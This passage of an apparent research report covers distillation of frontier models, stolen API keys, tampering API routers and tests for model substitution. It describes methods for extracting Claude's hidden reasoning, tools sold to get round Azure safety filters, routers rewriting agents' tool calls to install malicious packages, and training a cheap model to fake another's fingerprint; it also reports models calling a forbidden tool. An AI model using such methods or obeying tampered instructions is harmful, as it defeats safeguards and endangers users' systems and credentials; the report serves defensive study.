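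But the agencies' advisory is not entirely independent, since it repeats the finding about MiniMax's 24-hour switch. It also contains at least one date error, listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The advisory accuses Moonshot of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only Anthropic's Opus models. SecureWorld points out that the agencies inferred that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and present no direct evidence for it.

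The three companies accused in February had not answered media requests for comment when TechInformed reported the story. China's embassy in Washington later called similar White House accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

Sceptics mostly question whether the campaigns count as theft and how much they matter. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, and Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. This is a fair objection to calling every use of another model's answers theft, but a much weaker defence of false identities and stolen cards. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much distillation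 contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Counting exchanges shows how much text a company collected but doesn't measure how much its model improved.

### What distillation copies

A distiller gets only what a new model can learn from the answers collected, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets the model itself. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance but can sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

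The copy also goes out of date, so the distiller has to return for each new version. A developer therefore gets repeated chances to stop distillation.

Distillation can transfer abilities well beyond the subjects of the prompts. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training text contained little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the new model learning general reasoning, which helps with almost everything. Claude's safeguards do not carry over, so the new model's owner decides what it will refuse.

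The most valuable text is the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer. A student model trained on these steps can imitate them instead of having to work out the method from answers alone. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of the reasoning and a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to find the full reasoning when the conversation continues.

Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by saving the signature, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the signature back into the full text. Alibaba instead added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all of them failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

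### Stolen keys

A thief with a real customer's key can use a model without a false identity. Security researchers at Sysdig named this "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), they found thieves selling access to people a developer had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries.

Keys often leak because programmers leave them in published code. Anthropic described a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched them automatically for keys and passwords. The criminal appeared to work with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Members of the same operation stole AI keys from victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

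An attacker with a leaked AWS key can create a new user in the victim's account, subscribe to expensive models and generate extra keys for Bedrock, according to Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims*. The victim then has to find and remove the new user as well as cancel the leaked key. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in a November 2025 case Sysdig observed, an attacker went from leaked credentials to full control of an AWS account in eight minutes.

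The victim pays for whatever the thief uses. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that the bill could exceed $100,000 a day. Red Sky Alliance repeated that figure in September 2026, along with $46,000 a day for an earlier model, Claude 2. Both figures are estimates of what a thief could run up on models that are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss in 2026. Rankiteo reports more than 35,000 attack sessions in one operation, but that figure doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost.

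A request made with a stolen but valid key looks the same to the API as a legitimate one, as Red Sky Alliance points out, so the cloud company has to look for changes in the customer's usage. The customer can also set a spending alert, but a thief who uses a busy account sparingly might escape both checks.

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* cites Storm-2139, Microsoft's name for a group of resellers, as a leading case of AI abuse on Azure. Microsoft sued the group in December 2024, alleging that it had collected Azure customers' credentials from public websites. Some members built tools that used the credentials and got round the safety filters, others sold the tools, and buyers used them to make harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

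The case shows that relay operators can sell a way around the safeguards along with access to the models. The host, Microsoft, did the enforcement. It ran OpenAI's models and held the customers' accounts, so it had the evidence.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Outsiders can also reach a model through a company with legitimate access. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about 50 organisations because it is good at breaking into software. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using it since the day of the announcement.

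Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

Bloomberg reported that the group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. It showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks.

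Anthropic's August risk report confirmed that contractors were involved and traced the access to the API key they had obtained. This fits Bloomberg's account if the group needed the address to find the model and the key to use it.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have got in. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

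### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make each fraudulent account more expensive to open. In February Anthropic tightened these checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that relays had exploited most. Since then, it has also been able to demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

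Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but honest people who travel or use a privacy service may look like a relay's customers and have to hand over identity documents or lose access. Students and small start-ups have less paperwork to prove who they are, while a large relay can probably buy documents. Checking identity when an account opens also doesn't stop a thief from using a key stolen later from a verified company.

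Developers disagree about whether to ban companies by ownership. Anthropic refuses subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are. OpenAI and Google told the *Financial Times* in July that they served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The Pentagon lists all three companies as linked to China's military, but US rules at the time barred such customers from only a few of the strongest models. OpenAI said it forbids access from inside China but allows some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from permitted countries.

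Anthropic's rule denies Claude to people at these subsidiaries who aren't involved in training models, and Anthropic loses the revenue from them. The rule also pushes them toward relays, where they are harder to identify. OpenAI's rule keeps the customer's name attached to the account, which should help if the customer starts sending suspicious requests. But a subsidiary with legitimate access could pass answers to its parent company without a relay. The scale of Alibaba's campaign shows that an ownership ban doesn't keep a determined company out, though the ban gives Anthropic a clear reason to close the accounts it finds.

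### Detecting groups of accounts

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of relay accounts so it can act against them all together. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise distillation, and blocks requests when it is confident they are part of it. Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts shows that bans have limits, but each move costs the relay money and may expose more of its accounts.

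Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead distillers to switch to another. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills but gave up because Fable's filters interfered. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

Model developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Fable 5.1 introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Distillers often make such changes to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Honest API customers may also want to edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and presumably have to find another way to do so.

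The US agencies recommend going further by giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A developer might shorten the reasoning or vary its style, keeping the change secret because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. SecureWorld warns that a large business or someone running a benchmark can look like a distiller. Such a customer might pay full price for worse answers and, unlike a banned customer, not know to appeal. Anthropic's September list of defences doesn't include secret downgrades, though Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make its answers less useful for distillation.

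### Sharing evidence

A relay that spreads its traffic over several companies is easier to spot if those companies share information. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft.

Sharing matters most for services like Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see the requests. If Anthropic tells AWS that it has linked an internet address to a relay, AWS can look for that address in its own records. The agencies want API routers to take part too, because some remove information that identifies the user. But SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established system for sharing at this level, and that the agencies didn't say who would organise one or what legal protection members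 would get. Shared lists also mean that if one developer wrongly flags an honest company, that company might lose access to several models at once.

### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios announced that the government would share information about distillation with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that companies that depend on distillation will struggle as detection improves. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and complained formally to Beijing.

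Uren called these steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese developers, and compared them with two decades of ineffective American responses to the theft of trade secrets. He wanted tighter controls on chips, which Kratsios' memo didn't mention. A rule that took effect on 19 November was a step towards this. It required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres.

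Late in the year, the developers' own defences seemed to be having some effect. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and expected the new chip rule to push the release into 2027.

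This is one anonymous account of one model, and large models are often delayed for other reasons. In the same month, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which Deccan Chronicle carried on 17 November, found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

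## What can an API router see and change?

Customers of a relay or an honest API router have to trust whoever runs it, because their prompts and answers pass through it in readable form.

### Two encrypted connections

When a program connects directly to a developer's API, a protocol called TLS encrypts the text all the way from the customer's computer to the developer's servers. To use a router, the customer enters the router's internet address in place of the developer's, so the encrypted connection ends at the router. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe what a typical router does next:

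1. It decrypts the request and checks the customer's key.
2. It picks an account with a model provider from the pool it manages, and attaches that account's key.
3. It opens a second encrypted connection, to the provider, and sends the request.
4. It decrypts the answer, records how many tokens to bill for, and passes the answer to the customer.

Outsiders can't read either connection, but the router can read the whole exchange. It can use this access for ordinary work, such as converting a request from one provider's format to another's.

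Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent that connects to its model through a router, and asks it to repair a program that downloads web pages. The agent reads the project's files, including one that contains a database password, and sends them to the model. The router can save the password. The model replies with a tool call (an instruction for the agent's software to carry out) to install a package called "requests". The router can change the name to "reqeusts", the name of a malicious package that an attacker has published. The agent's software then installs that package, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

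The misspelling comes from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a commentary on a study of malicious routers. The altered instruction is still valid, and the programmer has no original to compare it with. A router can also alter text meant for people. If the model wrote that a policy covers flood damage, the router could change "covers" to "excludes" before the claims adjuster reads it.

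A request may pass through several routers. In an example that Crosley quotes, a programmer buys access from a seller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The seller buys it from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter to send the request to the model's host. Each of these three routers can read and change the text, but the programmer chose only the Taobao seller and can't see the other two.

### Aggregators, a company's own router and relays

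Authorised aggregators sell access to many models openly, under their own name. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

A company can also run a router itself, so that no additional company handles the text. LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source program for this, lets employees reach several providers with keys that the company issues, while the providers' keys stay on the company's server. Unauthorised relays work technically like aggregators, but use false or stolen accounts.

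| Router | Who can read the text on the way | Whose account the provider sees | Who loses access if the provider bans that account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, by default | OpenRouter | OpenRouter's | Every OpenRouter customer who uses that provider |
| OpenRouter, with the customer's own key | OpenRouter | The customer's | That customer and its users |
| LiteLLM, run by the customer | The customer's own administrators | The customer's | That customer and its users |
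| Unauthorised relay | The relay, and any others behind it | A false or stolen one | Nobody for long, since the relay switches accounts |

### Who answers for the users?

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, like Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, make the account holder responsible for everyone who uses the account, explicitly including people who reach the service through the account holder's own application. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies Anthropic's rules on responsibility and resale to Claude, so a router that buys Claude through Bedrock is still bound by them.

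OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* make customers responsible for all activity and charges under their keys, including unauthorized use, unless OpenRouter's own breach of the terms caused it. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, companies that build products on OpenRouter must also make sure that their users follow its acceptable use policy, or risk losing their accounts.

These clauses assign blame, but they don't identify the user who sent a request. Anthropic still has to ask each intermediary in turn, and a relay operator has no reason to answer truthfully.

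OpenRouter checks the text for child sexual abuse material, and whoever runs the model can still apply its own classifiers. The customer's administrator decides, for all the customer's users, whether OpenRouter logs prompts and whether zero data retention applies. But OpenRouter's *Terms of Service Enterprise* state that OpenRouter doesn't opt anyone out of training by model providers, so the customer has to check each provider's terms.

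### What a developer loses when thousands of users share an account

If 5,000 people each send 100 requests a day through one router account, someone who sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt adds only 0.06% to the account's traffic. A program that searches stored requests might still find the near-copies, but it couldn't determine whether one person or 50 sent them. It also couldn't find the sender's other requests, which matters most when an attacker has split a project into questions that each look innocent.

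A thief's unusual requests also don't stand out to the developer, because a large router's normal traffic already includes almost every kind of use. Requests arrive from the router's IP address, so the developer can't use it to check the user's country. If the developer finds a serious violation and the router won't help, the developer must either tolerate it or cut off thousands of honest users.

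With OpenRouter's default settings, the model provider may have stored the text of a request without knowing who wrote it, while OpenRouter knows which customer sent it but hasn't kept the text. To investigate a suspicious request, the two companies could match their records if the provider reported the request's time and length. A router could also attach a stable code to each user's requests, so that the provider could link them without learning the user's name. A developer could then block one code without blocking the account's other users, if it trusted the router to assign the codes honestly.

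A company that runs LiteLLM creates a smaller version of this problem, because all its employees may appear under a single key. But the company knows its staff and can investigate them.

### How often do routers tamper?

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router on an isolated computer, carried out every tool call that came back and watched what each one did. They also sent AWS keys and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet through the routers as bait. Nobody else had a reason to use these keys, so any use meant someone had copied them in transit.

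One paid router and eight free ones (2% of the free routers) inserted malicious code into tool calls. Someone used the AWS keys exposed to 17 free routers (just over 4%), and one free router emptied the wallet, which held less than $50. The sample included only 28 paid routers, so a single case gives little idea of how common tampering is among them.

The true numbers could be higher. According to Crosley, one of the malicious routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another tampered only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both. The researchers also couldn't detect a router that copied a key and never used it.

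Most of these routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and many resemble the relays that Anthropic has been banning. Liu and colleagues didn't test OpenRouter, so their rates are weak evidence about established aggregators.

An honest router can still forward traffic to a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses, and strangers built them into working chains of routers. About 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic passed through the relays. The researchers could see 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 401 of those sessions Codex was running commands without asking for approval. The users had presumably signed up with another service and had no way to know that their text was reaching these relays.

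### What customers of 20 relays received

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much less tampering but other problems. It tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the developers, and the other ten the same or more. The researchers sent identical requests to the relays and to the official APIs, then repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

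Wu and colleagues looked for malicious additions in 3,332 answers to coding and set-up questions and confirmed none. If the answers were independent of each other, the true rate on such questions would probably be below 0.09%. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' findings, because Wu and colleagues sent harmless, separate questions that contained no credentials, and never carried out the commands they received. They would have missed a router that tampers only with long, unsupervised sessions. Their sample also differed, covering only services with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal.

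In the first round, nine of the 20 relays gave less accurate answers than the official API for at least one model. Seven of the nine were cheap, but the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). These relays might have used a cheaper model, added their own instructions or changed the settings.

Four relays also returned calls to a tool that the researchers had declared but told the model not to use. The tool did nothing, so the calls were harmless. These relays returned 30 such calls in the first round, 24 of them from one service, while the official APIs returned none. The calls didn't recur in the second round, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the relay or the model behind it was responsible. They recommend that the customer's own software enforce restrictions on tools, so that an unexpected call is never carried out.

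Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API for the same requests. For one short question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added long hidden instructions to every prompt or inflated the count. The researchers could check charges against account balances at six relays, and all six had charged exactly their listed prices for the tokens they reported. Only one of those six was among the five with large surpluses, and it did charge customers for the extra tokens. Price lists alone therefore don't show whether a relay is cheaper than the developer's API.

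Wu and colleagues kept the relays' names private, so a buyer can't use the results to choose one.

### Would a coding agent notice?

Fu and colleagues tested what happens after a router has tampered with an answer. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, including ones that stole credentials, installed malicious packages or inserted bugs into the code. They ran four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) on three real programming tasks, replaying recorded answers from a model so that only the tampering differed. The crudest method replaced the model's whole answer with the malicious call. More careful methods kept the model's own instructions, added the malicious call, and rewrote the surrounding explanation so that the call seemed to belong.

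None of the agents blocked any malicious calls, even under stricter settings. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, is supposed to make no changes, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the router acts after the model has answered. Some agents have a second model review risky commands, but in these tests the review also went through the router.

The programmer might not notice either if they checked only whether the bug was fixed, because the agent often still fixed it. Tampering reduced the share of tasks completed by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models behind the agent, and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen models.

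These results apply to agents working largely unsupervised. Fu and colleagues didn't test the Claude Code setting where a person approves each action, so they didn't measure how often people would catch a suspicious command. They also wrote the attacks themselves and tried each one once per task.

They tested two defences on Claude Code:

- An allowlist, which permits only approved websites and packages, stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls.
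- A reviewing model that the agent reached directly, without the router, stopped between 39% and 64%. Depending on the reviewer and the method of attack, between 9% and 53% of the actions it blocked were harmless.

Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for a similar allowlist, which stopped every attack in their main test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. The results probably differ because the attacks were different. An allowlist can recognise an unknown website or package, but it has nothing to check when the router only inserts a bug. Even in their tests, the allowlist stopped no attacks once the attacker put the malicious code on an approved website.

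They proposed that model providers sign each tool call cryptographically, so that the customer's software could check the signature before acting. A router couldn't change the command without invalidating the signature. Crosley reports that they found no major provider doing this. Signing also wouldn't protect the database password in the earlier example, because the router reads the password before the provider has anything to sign.

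### When attackers get into the router's software

A company that runs LiteLLM itself doesn't have to trust an outside router, but it still has to trust the software. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the attackers had obtained an access token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. The malicious code searched each machine for secrets such as cloud keys and database passwords, and sent them to a website that imitated LiteLLM's.

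LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the attack but says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says they were available for two hours and 32 minutes and downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI's time is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the library and removed the packages. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the software during a window of more than five hours to check for the malicious versions. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of organisations affected was probably far lower than 119,000. Companies that used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe, because it installs preset versions of its components.

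Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives a different cause, "dependency confusion", in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of a genuine one. The accounts from PyPI and LiteLLM contradict that. Help Net Security also points out that the malicious code had access to every request and answer on affected systems. PyPI and LiteLLM describe stolen secrets but don't report any altered answers.

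Crosley describes a separate flaw that LiteLLM fixed in August. Before the fix, anyone with a valid key to a company's LiteLLM server could make the server send the company's provider keys to a machine of their choice. A contractor with permission to ask a model a few questions could have stolen the keys that gave the whole company its paid access.

### AEGIS, a router that can't read the text

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to let a router work without giving its operator access to the text. A small program handles the text inside an enclave, the kind of isolated environment that can also protect weights. The rest of the router is ordinary software that runs outside the enclave and handles logins, billing and the choice of account.

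1. A program on the customer's computer asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that it is running the published code. If the check fails, the program sends nothing.
2. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the operator sees only encrypted data.
3. The operator's software chooses an account and supplies its key. It can select a destination only from a list built into the enclave's code.
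4. The enclave sends the request to the provider unchanged and returns the answer unchanged. It gives the operator's software the token counts, but none of the text.

The check in step 1 is useful only if the published code is trustworthy. Xie and colleagues kept the code that customers need to trust short, at 851 lines, so that a customer or a coding agent could review it. When they planted ten faults in it as a test, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The operator must also record each version in a public log, which makes it harder to secretly give one customer a different version.

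They tried four kinds of attack: changing a command, swapping a package, tampering only under chosen conditions and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them. A short request through AEGIS took 5.7 milliseconds longer than a direct one, and using any router would add 3.7 of those. A request of 4 megabytes took 183 milliseconds longer. A model typically needs about a second to answer, so most users wouldn't notice the delay.

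With AEGIS, the operator can still see when a customer sends a request, how long the text is and which provider receives it. Earlier research has shown that the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces of an answer can be enough to reconstruct some of its text. Padding the pieces to a uniform size would help, but the prototype doesn't do this.

The design also assumes that the enclave hardware works. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so an operator with physical access to the machine might be able to break in. Their prototype runs on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which would make a break-in difficult for an operator who only rents the machine, but customers then have to trust AWS. The company that receives the enclave's requests can still read the text. OpenRouter, one of the prototype's three destinations, would see every prompt the enclave sent it.

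Sealing the router makes enforcement harder, because an operator that can't read prompts can't screen them for abuse unless it puts the filter inside the enclave. The developer also still has many users behind one account. A relay that makes money by selling its customers' conversations has no reason to install AEGIS, so the protection depends on customers refusing to use routers that can't pass the check.

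## How can a customer or developer check which model answered?

A router that can read and rewrite requests can also send them to a different model from the one the customer chose, and so can a host. Large models are expensive to run, so a company that charges for one and quietly runs a cheaper one keeps the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely replacements: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned version, or a quantised copy, whose weights the host has rounded to fewer bits to save memory. The paper also gives a more innocent explanation, that a busy service may send some requests to whichever version has spare capacity.

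A router or host can also change the answers without changing the model, for example by adding instructions or a stricter filter, which could make the same model look much weaker to a customer. In a pilot for their study of 20 relays, Wu and colleagues instructed Claude Opus to refuse explicitly when it didn't know an answer, and it got 6 of 40 questions right. After they removed the instruction, it got 20 right.

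Substituting one model for another is a problem when nobody discloses it, but some substitutions are part of the advertised service. For example, customers of Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock know that Opus 4.8 answers when a filter catches a harmful prompt.

### Asking the model

A model's statement about its identity comes from its training and from any instructions the host or router adds. Cai and colleagues asked several open models who they were, 500 times each. The models usually gave the right family name and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Adding the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" often made other companies' models hide their real identity.

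The model name that the API returns with each answer doesn't prove which model answered, because the router's operator controls it. In Wu and colleagues' study, the name one relay returned for GPT-6 Astra included a date in 101 of 185 answers but not in the rest.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns the question into a standard statistical test. The customer sends each prompt many times to both the suspect service and a trusted one. The null hypothesis is that both services draw their answers from the same probability distribution. The customer rejects it if the two sets of answers differ more than chance would plausibly explain.

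Such a test can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a real difference. The customer sets the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5% or 1%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score for how similar two answers are, and compares average scores:

MMD² = (average within the trusted set) + (average within the suspect set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

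If both sets come from the same distribution, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose a customer asks a trusted service and a suspect service ten times each to pick heads or tails. The trusted service picks heads nine times and the suspect service three times. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two random draws from the trusted set (with the first answer put back before the second draw) match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two draws from the suspect set match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and one draw from each set with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The distance between the sets is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.72.

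To judge whether 0.72 is large, the customer repeatedly splits all 20 answers at random into two groups of ten and measures the distance between the groups. About 2% of these splits give a distance of 0.72 or more, so the customer would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level but would need more answers to reject it at 1%.

The real test uses longer answers and scores each pair by counting the positions where their tokens or characters match. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the simpler match-or-no-match score to compare which tool a model chooses, which suits customers who run agents.

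In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon Bedrock failed several, while Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed all of theirs. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, but the company did not see the results before publication.

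A failed test doesn't prove that a provider is dishonest. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model through OpenRouter. They attributed the differences to quantisation and low-level GPU software. If differences are this common, a customer needs to know how large one is before accusing a provider.

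The test can also miss changes. Cai and colleagues found that it rarely detected 8-bit quantisation of smaller models at all.

### When only some answers come from a substitute

A provider can make detection harder by sending most requests to the real model. If the suspect service in the heads-or-tails example used its substitute for only a fifth of requests, it would pick heads 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, and the distance would fall from 0.72 to about 0.029.

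That is one twenty-fifth of the original distance, because the MMD² shrinks with the square of the substituted share. In ten answers, the customer would typically see nine heads from one service and eight from the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Catching the substitution would take roughly 25 times as many answers.

Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its quantised copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

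### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs report the probability the model gave each token. Someone who has the weights can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the probabilities. If the trusted copy gives a token a 90% probability and the service reports 70%, the service is probably running something else. One long answer allows hundreds of comparisons, so this method can detect quantisation that a reader couldn't notice from the text alone.

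Cai and colleagues considered comparing token probabilities the strongest software method, but still not accurate enough. Even when a provider runs the model it claims to, the probabilities vary slightly with the type of GPU and the software version. Many services also don't report them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Bedrock gave none.

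A customer without the weights could compare the probabilities from a router with those from the developer's own API, if both report them. This should identify each substituted answer, even when the router mixes them with answers from the real model. But a dishonest provider can stop reporting probabilities, or recognise common test prompts and send only those to the real model.

### Fingerprint prompts

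A fingerprint is a pattern of answers that distinguishes one model from others. A program called LLMmap sends a service a few carefully chosen prompts and matches the replies against those of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test eight models on each of three popular relays. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. On two of the relays, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

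In a controlled trial, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, so false alarms at that rate would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches. It missed 5% of substitutions, compared with about 19% for the MMD test. However, in four of the 11 cases the match was a newer or larger model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Such a swap is unlikely to save a relay money, so the program may have confused closely related models. Three relays are also too small a sample to support conclusions about the whole market.

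A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched on all three relays, but for unknown reasons the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin designed a fingerprint test, IRIS, to catch services that answer some requests with the real model and others with a substitute. IRIS requests random digits or coin flips, which models produce with recognisable biases. It then looks for individual answers that the real model would almost never give, rather than averaging a few substituted answers together with many from the real model.

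If a provider substitutes a share ε of answers, and the substitute produces a tell with probability q, the number of queries needed to keep the chance of missing it below δ is

ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Suppose a substitute model gives 10% of the answers, and half of its answers contain a tell, meaning a feature the real model almost never produces. A tester then needs about 60 queries (3.0 / 0.05) to keep the chance of missing the substitute to 5%. The number of queries grows with 1/ε, where ε is the substitute's share of answers, rather than with 1/ε². But because a single tell raises an alarm, the real model must produce one less than about once in 1,200 answers to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 60 queries. If the two models are too alike for that, the number of queries again grows with 1/ε².

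The researchers tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. When 30% of answers were substituted, IRIS detected 85% of mixtures on average using 80 queries, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which IRIS could not separate well enough. Many of those pairs were closely related models, the kind of substitute a careful provider would choose.

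Wu and colleagues tested for substitution using factual and reasoning questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. In their simulations, when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a tenth of the answers in place of Claude Opus 5, the test detected it 94% of the time. The test did much worse when the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-6 Astra, detecting it 4% of the time when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers and 78% when it supplied half. These rates are optimistic because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same substitute models.

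Six of the real relays gave less accurate answers than the official API in both rounds of tests. Another looked normal in the first round, but later it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Part of its traffic was probably reaching an older model, which a customer who tested it only in the first round would have missed.

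### Faking a fingerprint

A provider that knows how customers test can train a cheap model to pass their tests. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, did this with a method called GhostPrint. They collected the stronger model's answers to the kinds of prompts the test uses and fine-tuned a small add-on to the weaker model to imitate them. They also had the weaker model write several answers to each prompt and trained on the one most likely to fool the test.

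| Weaker model posing as a stronger one | Passed LLMmap before training | Passed LLMmap after training | Passed the MMD test after training |
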